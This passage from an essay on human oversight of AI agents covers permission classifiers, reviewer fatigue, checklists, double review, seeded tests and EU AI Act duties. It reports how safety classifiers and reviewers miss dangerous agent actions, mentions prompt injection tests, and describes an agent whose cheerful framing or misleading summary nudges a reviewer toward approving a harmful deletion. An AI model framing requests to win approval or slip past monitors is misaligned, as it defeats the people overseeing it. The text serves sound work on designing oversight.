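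People in manual mode may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the mode with the higher percentage could have the lower overall rate of serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, 6.3 in every 10,000 manual sessions would contain serious harm, compared with 7.2 in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how often sessions of each kind were flagged.

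Prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs add little to the case for the classifier. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the classifier could have prevented very few. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Another kind of filter learns what a particular user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed 205 people about which data they would let an agent share, then trained a system to predict their answers. Its predictions were correct 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when it made only its most confident predictions and left at least a quarter of decisions to the user. However, predicting what a user would allow doesn't show that allowing it is safe. Many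 participants allowed too much or too little, and a filter trained on the decisions of someone who approves 97% of requests by reflex would learn to approve almost everything.

### Actions that nobody sees

A filter's misses are harder to discover than a reviewer's, because no person looked at those actions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk wasn't. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project.

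The classifier did poorly even on the 160 actions it examined. It caught 29.7% of those that it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others:

d′ = −0.53 − (−0.47) = −0.06

That is no better than chance. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's much better figures, because their own test deliberately used ambiguous tasks. They also ran it before the improvements that Anthropic announced in August. But a user who saw only the occasional fallback request could not have known which of the two situations they were in.

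A person can check a random sample of the actions that the filter allowed, but this finds rare failures slowly. If one allowed action in 1,000 is harmful, a person who checks 100 allowed actions has about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one.

Having a person check everything the filter allows may not add much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the value of a second check depends on how many of the first check's misses it catches, rather than on its overall accuracy. Anthropic's testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the classifier allowed.

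Filtering can also make dangerous actions rarer among those a person reviews, and people more often miss what they rarely encounter. Whether this happens depends on what the filter removes. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous. If the filter removes 900 safe actions, 10 of the remaining 100 are dangerous, which should make them easier to spot. If it instead blocks 9 of the dangerous actions and sends everything else to the reviewer, only one dangerous action gets through, but it is 1 in 991 and the reviewer is very likely to miss it.

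People may also lose the skill of reviewing if software does most of it. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves operators to handle unusual and difficult situations but deprives them of the everyday practice that would prepare them. A Claude Code user who gets an approval request after three consecutive blocks is in a similar position, since software has handled the easy decisions and this one probably requires some understanding of what the agent has been doing.

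Approving a hundred harmless commands a day is poor practice for recognising a dangerous one. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who handles a hundred a day will see one about every hundred days, and if they approve it they may never find out. Keeping reviewers in the habit of clicking "approve" is therefore a weak reason to keep asking them. Sending them fewer requests may help more, but only if they use the time saved to read the remaining ones properly.

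## Procedures that protect attention and judgement during review

An agent is clearing leftover test accounts out of a company's live customer database. The administrator has checked five of the twelve steps in the agent's script when her manager phones about the budget. The call lasts 25 minutes and goes badly. She returns at ten to four, annoyed and due to give a demonstration at four. The agent finished its preparations while she was away. It tells her that everything is on track for her demo and that it only needs her approval to delete the test accounts.

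The fault is in step seven, which she hasn't read. It selects all 612 accounts whose email address contains "test", and 212 of them belong to employees of a customer called Greatest Foods.

One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved an agent's requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions one prompt at a time approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%).

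Sending the reviewer fewer requests would help with fatigue, but she ought to see this one. The procedures below are meant to help her review it better. Mitchell and colleagues recommend many of them to companies that use agents, but most trials of these procedures were in other kinds of work.

| Procedure | Trial with reviewers of AI agents? | Source of the best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts, breaks and rotation | No | Cancer screening, radiology, airport baggage |
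| Holding requests until a pause | No | Office notifications |
| Resumption note | No | Office tasks, hospital handovers |
| Checklist | Partly, on plans written by AI | Surgery, AI-assisted writing |
| Own view first | No, but on AI advice | Food choices, pathology |
| Neutral evidence | Yes | Approval requests from an agent |
| Delay | No, but on AI advice | Food choices |
| Recusal and separation | No | Pollution audits |
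| Second reviewer | No | Breast screening |

### Shifts, breaks and rotation

Short shifts and breaks are meant to stop reviewers checking before their attention falls. Some employers already require them. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports rules for breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in baggage screening.

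Their own study casts doubt on such rules. It followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of about 1.07 million women in England, working at their own pace and choosing their own breaks. The share of cancers they detected didn't fall over as many as 200 women in a row, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman from 74 to 55 seconds. The experts had become less willing to recall women, which mostly spared healthy women further tests.

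A break of 20 minutes or more partly reversed the change. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between those two recall rates amounts to 28,400 false alarms, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions of whatever length the expert chooses. They also describe a field study in which baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes caught the same share of simulated threats as those who worked for up to 60 minutes and took breaks when they wanted.

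I wouldn't apply this to coding agents without more evidence, because these experts read at least 5,000 mammograms a year and know that a miss could kill someone. If breaks make reviewers more willing to refuse, that may also be what a company needs when its reviewers approve 97% of requests.

The case for limiting the length of the whole working day is stronger. *Fatigue in radiology* reports on 8,062 images read by ten trainee radiologists during shifts of more than ten hours. The trainees' first reading differed in a major way from the final one in 2% of images from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies with longer shifts and heavier workloads. Harder cases late in the day could explain part of this.

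Rotation moves a reviewer to different work before the requests all start to look alike. Faas and colleagues followed a group of tutors, who found reviewing more stimulating once they could filter conversations and choose where to concentrate, though this doesn't necessarily mean they caught more problems. Unlike a break, rotation also requires the next person to learn what the agent has been doing.

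None of this would help the administrator much, who has just spent 25 minutes away from the screen. A few more minutes might let her annoyance fade, but they would also delay her further.

### Held requests and resumption notes

Holding requests means that software waits for a natural pause before showing the reviewer anything new. Airline crews in the United States have followed a similar rule since 1981. Below 10,000 feet, they may do only what is needed to fly the aircraft safely. Iqbal and Bailey (2008) built software that delayed notifications until people reached a break in their work. People felt less frustrated and responded faster than when notifications appeared immediately.

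Software can't stop the administrator's manager from interrupting her, but it could delay the agent's messages. She would then return to step six instead of a cheerfully worded request to delete everything. The drawback is that the agent has to wait. Warnings that something is going wrong must still get through immediately, but agents are poor at judging which of their messages are urgent.

A resumption note records the goal, the last step the reviewer verified and the question still open. She might write, "Delete leftover test accounts only. Steps 1–5 verified. How does step 7 decide what counts as a test account?" This takes perhaps half a minute. When she returns, the note helps her remember where she was and makes it hard to resume at step eight by mistake. In this case, answering the open question would also lead her straight to the fault.

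The closest laboratory evidence is from Leroy and Glomb (2018), who had some people write a brief plan for returning to a task before they turned to an interruption. Those people did better on the interrupting task, which suggests that writing the plan frees attention but doesn't show that it prevents mistakes when people return to the original task.

Hospitals provide better evidence on mistakes, because a doctor handing over patients at the end of a shift faces much the same problem as a reviewer who pauses and resumes later. Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a structured handover in nine children's hospitals, with a summary of each patient, a to-do list and plans for what might go wrong. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The programme also included training and observation, so the written part may account for only some of the reduction.

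People under pressure are the most likely to skip the note. The administrator probably wouldn't stop to write one with the phone ringing, so software should record each step as she verifies it and leave her to write only the open question. The agent shouldn't write that question, because she would then return to the agent's idea of what needs checking. A note can also go out of date. If the agent rewrites step three during the call, "steps 1–5 verified" is no longer true, and the software should remove the mark.

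### Checklists

With a checklist, reviewers answer the same questions whether they are having a good day or a bad one. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found only a small change in deaths, from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been due to chance. One possible reason the change was so small is that many staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

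Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on AI systems, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by an AI system. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to answer questions about the assumptions behind each step, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both, while others got no questions.

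People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than people who answered what-if questions. But they didn't do significantly better than people who got no questions, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose its checklist by asking reviewers which they liked would have picked the less effective one.

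The choice of questions matters a great deal in the database case. A reviewer asked "Is this the right database?" could correctly answer yes and still miss the fault, because the leftover accounts are in the live database. Asking "How did the agent choose these records, and have you looked at ten of them?" would probably expose the fault, because ten accounts drawn at random from the 612 would include at least one from Greatest Foods about 99% of the time.

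### Recording a view before seeing the agent's

If a reviewer writes down an answer before seeing the agent's, the agent's answer can't serve as the starting point, and any disagreement becomes visible. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this procedure and two other cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt quick judgements and push people to think.

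In one study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system suggested an answer and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or ask for it.

| When the suggestion was wrong | Followed it | Found the right ingredient |
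|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| The three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI system | – | 49% |

The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the improvement wasn't specific to the own-answer-first design. They recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing the wrong suggestion. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing. People tended to handle wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which will tempt companies to switch such designs off.

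Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the AI's can still shift toward it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave an estimate, saw an AI system's estimate, and then gave a final one. A normalised version of the weight of advice, which measures how far people move toward advice, averaged 0.51. The pathologists moved toward the AI's estimate whether it made their own better or worse. The effect seemed stronger under time stress, which the administrator also faces.

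People can also be too reluctant to take AI advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten sets of data on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. People kept a correct first answer 80% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, but adopted correct advice only 34% of the time when their first answer was wrong. This trade-off is fairly good for oversight, since a needless refusal usually does less harm than a deleted database.

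*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies the same idea to AI-assisted social science by having researchers approve the method before anyone can see the results. It didn't measure how the researchers behaved when they gave approval, so it can't show that committing to a method early improved their judgement.

The administrator can't write her own version of a twelve-step script each time, but she can predict one number. Before the request opens, the software asks how many accounts she expects to delete. She knows the testers made about 400, so she types 400, and the software shows her number next to the 612 in the request. The software makes the comparison, so she doesn't have to be alert enough to notice that something is odd. This fails if she has no idea and types a guess, or if she has already seen the agent's figure.

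### Evidence without the agent's wording

The agent's message mentions her demonstration, which gives her a reason to want the deletion but doesn't show that it is safe. A neutral request would omit the demonstration and describe the deletion from recorded events rather than the agent's own account. It might read: "This permanently deletes 612 accounts. The agent selected them in step seven because their email addresses contain 'test'. You asked it to delete only leftover test accounts."

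In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions, often because of something the agent had done several steps earlier. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had said to leave out.

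| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions refused | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 s | 1.4 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 13% | 39 s | 1.6 |
| The same facts with a statement of the consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 s | 1.8 |

The d′ values, calculated here from the study's counts, show that reviewers got better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones. They also became more willing to refuse actions in general, whether safe or unsafe, which explains part of the drop in unsafe approvals.

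Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence, which only rearranged the facts, reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 both with and without the statement. The trial didn't vary the tone of the requests, so the value of removing friendly or urgent wording is still an inference.

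With the statement, reviewers take about 17 seconds longer per decision and refuse more safe actions than with a short description. A worse failure can occur when the software behind the statement misses something. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the rest, a reviewer could have read a clear, neutral and reassuring description of a harmful action.

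### A delay before irreversible actions

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an extra confirmation before an agent takes an irreversible step. The confirmation could include a short wait, which would give annoyed reviewers time to calm down and keep hurried ones from saving time by clicking fast.

Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with a 30-second wait is the best evidence for making reviewers wait, but its participants waited before they saw the AI system's suggestion. The researchers attribute the effect to people forming their own answer during the wait. If the administrator has already read the agent's message, a greyed-out "approve" button may only give her 30 seconds to think about her demonstration. Putting the wait before the message would be closer to what the experiment tested.

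A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 requests would take more than eight hours. If only the eight or so irreversible requests had the wait, it would take about four minutes. The reviewer may still spend that time in another window and come back to click.

A longer delay can come after the approval. The software could hide the 612 accounts for a week before erasing them, so that somebody can restore them when people at Greatest Foods complain that they can't log in. This limits the harm from a bad review but doesn't improve the review itself. It works for deletions, but not for an email that has already gone out.

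### Recusal and separation

The administrator has a reason to want approval, and recusal would take this decision away from her. A recusal rule should depend on facts that others can see, such as a deadline or ownership of the project, because people are bad at noticing their own bias. Mood is a less justified basis for the rule because the evidence that passing anger distorts decisions is weak.

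The best trial of separating reviewers from the people they review comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors kept reporting readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them from a central fund. They also had others repeat some measurements, and later paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The trial can't show how much of this came from the separation and how much from the rechecking.

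Gaube and colleagues' oversight framework puts the people who do a task with an AI system in one layer and the people who oversee it in another. With coding agents, one person usually fills both roles. Separating the roles for every command would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but it is practical for the few commands that can't be undone.

Recusal can leave the decision to someone who knows less about the case. A colleague has no demonstration at four, but he may not know that the testers made only about 400 accounts. Recusal can also become a formality. If the administrator picks the colleague and asks him to "just click this" as a favour, he is like an auditor chosen by the factory he audits. Assigning the colleague by rota would be safer.

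### Second reviewers

Instead of replacing the administrator, the company could require two people to approve. Suppose that each misses 30% of dangerous requests, and that either can block one. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In general, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss makes the other's no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same requests. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5,

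0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%

When the first reviewer misses a dangerous request, the second also misses it 65% of the time, instead of the 30% expected if their errors were independent. More than twice as many dangerous requests therefore get past both reviewers.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 0.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 30% |

Adding a second independent reviewer helps little if both reviewers are weak. If each missed 86% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, about 75% of those commands would get past both, even if their errors were uncorrelated.

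Breast screening suggests how correlated two reviewers' errors might be, because many programmes have two experts read every mammogram. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, which covered 28,636 women, single reading detected 87.8% of cancers and double reading 94.8%. If both readers were equally good and a cancer counted as found if either noticed it, independent errors would have left 1.5% undetected. Double reading missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.35. This estimate is rough because it rests on a difference of 11 cancers, 148 found instead of 137.

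A larger study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, covers 99,013 screens in which the second radiologist didn't know the first one's decision. The second radiologist added 82 cancers to the 616 that the first had found, and 530 false alarms to the first's 2,312. Each extra cancer therefore took about 1,200 extra readings and brought six or seven healthy women back for tests. That may be worthwhile to find a cancer, but so much extra review would be absurd for most of what a coding agent does, so the method makes sense only for requests like the administrator's.

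Two reviewers' errors become correlated when the same thing misleads both of them, and with agents the most likely cause is a shared summary. Suppose 40% of dangerous requests come with a misleading summary, and each reviewer misses 60% of those requests but only 10% of the rest. Each reviewer misses 30% overall. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same request 9% of the time, but here both miss 15%, even if they never speak to each other. If the administrator and her colleague both read that the agent will delete "612 test accounts", the second signature adds little. The colleague needs to start from the script and the list of accounts.

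A shared mood can do the same, as when two people on one team are both annoyed after the same meeting or both counting on the same demonstration. Asking a colleague from another department avoids this, though he may know less about the data.

The second reviewer may also know what the first decided. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied this in 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group, so a second reader who defers to the first also prevents that further review.

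When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they could see that decision. This offers only limited reassurance for oversight, where the fear is that one approval will lead to another, because about 95% of first readings end without a recall and a second reader who can't see the decision already expects that result. In a Dutch programme that Cooper and colleagues cite, pairs of readers detected 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first decision and 76% when they could. Neither study assigned readers to the two arrangements at random, and Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in cancers detected.

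Hiding the first verdict takes almost no effort in software. The colleague should get a fresh request that doesn't show the administrator's approval and preferably doesn't reveal that anyone else will review it. People who know that someone else is checking may leave the hard part to that person.

One way to save the second person's time is to call on them only when the first person and the AI system disagree. Berger and colleagues estimated that having a person and an AI system judge each case separately, with a second person settling disagreements, would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. The second person would be needed in 22% to 49% of cases. The estimate recombines answers that people had given alone, so nobody in the study worked this way.

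When the AI system was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, a serious drawback for oversight that the average hides. The second person rejected the system's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people often got the same cases wrong as the system did. For a deletion from a live database, it would be safer to treat any disagreement as a refusal until the two people have talked.

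The second reader can also be software. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* draws on a trial in which one reader with detection software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.06 for two readers. Using the software took less of the experts' time but led to more recalls, 3.9% instead of 3.4%.

Software and people may make different mistakes. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's works out to only about 0.09, but the testers missed too many of the commands for this to help. A review by the administrator's colleague is worth the time only if the colleague opens step seven, and he is more likely to do that if asked how the agent chose the accounts than if asked to confirm.

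## Measuring reviewers' performance, and the legal duties and limits

A company that adopts a checklist or a second reviewer needs to find out whether it works. It can do this with seeded test cases, which are known bad items placed harmlessly among real ones, by counting how many the reviewers stop. The approval log can't provide this count because it doesn't record which requests were dangerous.

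### Fake bombs in real suitcases

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for at least twenty years, with a system called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Agence Europe reported that EU rules in force since February 2008 provide for a minimum and maximum share of such images and regular updates to the collection.

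*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software drew fake threats at random from about 1,000 images, with a target of adding one to 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew that the tests happened but not when. When a screener pressed the button to report a threat, the software immediately revealed whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without the fake item; otherwise, staff checked the bag.

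A company could do the same with approval requests. It could draw test cases at random from past incidents and near misses, and have software show one in place of the agent's next request. The software must block the dangerous command whatever the reviewer answers, as Anthropic's test did. It should then immediately reveal the test, explain anything the reviewer missed, and bring back the real request for a fresh decision. If it waited until the end of the week, a reviewer who thought they had just approved deleting a customer database might start restoring it from a backup.

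Immediate disclosure may lead screeners who meet threats only in tests to assume that a bag is safe once the software tells them it contains no fake. Similarly, a reviewer who refuses a command and sees no test message could assume that the command was safe. Buser and colleagues recommend also keeping covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A similar test for an agent might involve planting a misleading instruction in a copy of a real project and checking whether the reviewer approves the resulting action.

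### Fourteen out of twenty

Suppose the administrator gets 20 seeded cases in a month and catches 14. Her catch rate is 70%, but the 95% interval is roughly 48% to 85%. She may be missing about half of the dangerous requests or only about one in seven.

Luck alone can make a team look uneven. If 50 reviewers all had a true catch rate of 70%, the lowest score in a typical month would be about 9 out of 20 and the highest about 18. A manager who retrained the lowest scorer would probably see an improvement the next month just because that person had better luck. If the administrator kept catching 70% for six months, or 84 out of 120, the interval would narrow to between 61% and 77%.

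Buser and colleagues examined the same problem through reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. They found that reliability grew with the number of tests as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original set of tests and k is the new number of tests divided by the original number. In the first half-year, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. For 20 tests, k is 20/93 and the formula gives about 0.33, so about two-thirds of the variation in monthly scores would be chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 tests, depending on the half-year.

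The average screener had 345 tests in six months, but many reviewers of agents would have far fewer. Someone who gets 100 requests a day, 3% of them tests, would need about 33 working days to reach 100 tests. If a filter cut the requests to 8 a day, reaching 100 tests would take more than 400 working days. Filtering protects the reviewer's attention but makes it harder to measure. A company could respond by raising the share of tests, or by pooling the whole team's results and using them to judge procedures rather than people.

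Pooled results could also show whether a deadline affects judgement. The company could place tests at random times and compare the catch rate in the hour before a deadline with the rate at other times, without needing to know how any reviewer felt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 50%, it would need about 90 tests in each group.

Judging reviewers only by their catch rate rewards them for refusing everything. According to Buser and colleagues' *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), many airports make screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate retrain and pass a test before they resume work, which gives screeners a reason to reject bags when in doubt. They couldn't calculate false alarm rates because the system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags rejected, and many of those broke other rules, such as the limit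 on liquids. A company that tests reviewers of agents should also plant safe requests and count how many the reviewers refuse.

### Tests that are too easy or too obvious

The screeners' catch rate on fake threats rose over the four years, and their scores bunched together near the top. By the last half-year, it took 189 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7, up from 93. The data were not enough to tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

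Some fake images are also easy to recognize as fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 test images, and by their ratings 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. A typical unrealistic scene was a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. A screener who learns to look for such oddities could score well and still miss a real bomb.

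Screeners did worse against real items than against fakes, passing 79% of 1,184 covert tests. But scores on fakes helped identify the better screeners. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on fakes had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which corresponds to a pass rate of roughly 85% instead of 79%.

A seeded approval request can also look odd, for instance by naming a database the agent has never used. It should fit the task and have a believable history. Reviewers talk to each other, so if they all received the same case, they would soon recognize it as a test.

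Tests may improve review directly, because they make bad requests less rare. In the earlier calculation, where one request in 10,000 was dangerous, the careful reader caught one about every 69 hours. If one request in 50 is a test, the same reader catches one about every 21 minutes. More frequent catches give reviewers feedback and some reward for reading. But if reviewers can tell the tests from real requests, real threats remain as rare as before. People also raise more false alarms when they expect more threats, which is another reason to plant safe requests as well.

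### Time, clicks and gaze

Seeded cases measure reviewers' performance well, but only on a few decisions. Software can record something about every decision, and those records are much more useful for detecting a bad review than for confirming that a review was good.

Review time is an imperfect measure of attention. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word script takes two minutes to read, so someone who approves it after four seconds hasn't read it. A reviewer who takes two minutes may still have spent them answering an email. It is more informative to check whether a reviewer spends more time on longer and more complex requests. Even then, working faster doesn't prove carelessness, since the mammography experts in England sped up during a session without detecting a smaller share of cancers.

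A falling refusal rate may mean that the reviewer is tired or that the agent has improved. If software assigns requests at random, a lasting difference between two reviewers' refusal rates is more likely to come from the reviewers than from the requests, but it doesn't show which reviewer is right. If a reviewer refuses similar requests far less often just before their own deadlines, the deadlines may be biasing their decisions.

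The most useful thing to record is probably which evidence the reviewer opened. In the administrator's case, the record would show that she had opened steps one to five but not step seven, and the software could display a warning about this before she approved the deletion. But once reviewers know this is recorded, some will open every step without reading it.

An eye tracker can show whether a reviewer looked at a step in an agent's work, but not whether they noticed a problem in it. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe put a small picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for signs of cancer. Twenty of them didn't notice the gorilla, and most of those had looked straight at it.

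Driver-monitoring systems use a camera to follow a driver's eyes or head and sound a warning when the driver looks away for too long. This is reasonable because a driver should mostly be watching the road, but a reviewer often needs to look at more than the request. A reviewer who looks away from it may be checking the documentation or reading the news. A camera could more easily detect that a reviewer has left their desk or is falling asleep.

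None of these signs reveals much about emotion. An angry reviewer and a calm one can open the same files and take the same time. Software designed to detect emotion from faces relies on poor evidence, because people's expressions vary so much. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they aren't.

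### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or grade students. An agent that clears out old test accounts normally isn't high-risk, so these duties probably wouldn't cover the administrator's work.

Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that develop high-risk systems. They must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires that reviewers be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. Awareness is a modest goal, since people can know about a bias and still deny that it affects them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that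 governance frameworks barely address whether reviewers can realistically meet such requirements at each decision.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A reviewer with too many requests to read arguably lacks that support, but the Act sets no maximum workload or minimum catch rate.

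Neither article applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The ban on inferring workers' emotions keeps its earlier date, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms.

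| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Oversight duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Act also classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. A company that uses AI to score its reviewers will therefore need people to oversee the scoring. Counting how many seeded cases a reviewer caught probably doesn't involve an AI system.

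### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. This generally makes it illegal for an employer in the EU to use software that detects when a reviewer is angry and sends the next dangerous request to someone else.

The ban covers only some systems that infer emotions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, a definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out its interpretation of the ban. According to Freshfields, biometric data here includes facial expressions, posture and typing patterns. CMS's *EU Commission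 issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives software that infers emotions from written text as an example of what falls outside the ban.

Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so an employer may use AI to detect tired pilots or drivers. The Commission also distinguishes an expression from the feeling behind it. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives the example of software that may detect that a worker is smiling but may not infer that the worker is happy.

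Applied to a reviewer, the rules seem to work out as follows.

| What the employer does | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Counts how many seeded cases the reviewer catches | No |
| Uses a camera to detect drowsiness | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Records which lines the reviewer looked at | No, if the software infers no emotion |
| Infers anger from the reviewer's face or typing rhythm | Yes, unless an exception applies |
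| Infers anger from the wording of the reviewer's messages | No, because the text isn't biometric data |

Attention is the difficult case because it lies somewhere between a physical state and an emotion. In the guidelines' examples from education, a school may track students' eyes during an online exam to see where they are looking, but not to detect anxiety, and it may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. By analogy, a company could record whether the administrator looked at step seven, but it should avoid software that judges from her face whether she is engaged.

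The Commission's guidelines define the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that the exceptions don't cover general wellbeing, so a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains illegal. The guidelines also limit "safety" to protecting life and health, not property. An employer might justify monitoring someone who supervises a surgical robot for signs of panic, but not someone who guards a customer database.

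A practice that falls outside the ban can still be illegal. Data protection law continues to apply, and Article 2 of the Act allows member states to give workers more protection. The guidelines also don't bind courts, which may interpret the ban differently.

The ban probably weakens oversight very little, because the evidence that passing moods distort a reviewer's decisions is weak and faces are a poor guide to mood. Employers may still monitor fatigue, ask who has a deadline, and let reviewers hand over a decision when they are upset.

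### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer gets 400 requests in an eight-hour shift and needs 90 seconds to examine each one properly. Examining all 400 would take ten hours, so at least 80 will go through without proper examination, however hard the reviewer works. Suppose one of those 80 turns out to be harmful.

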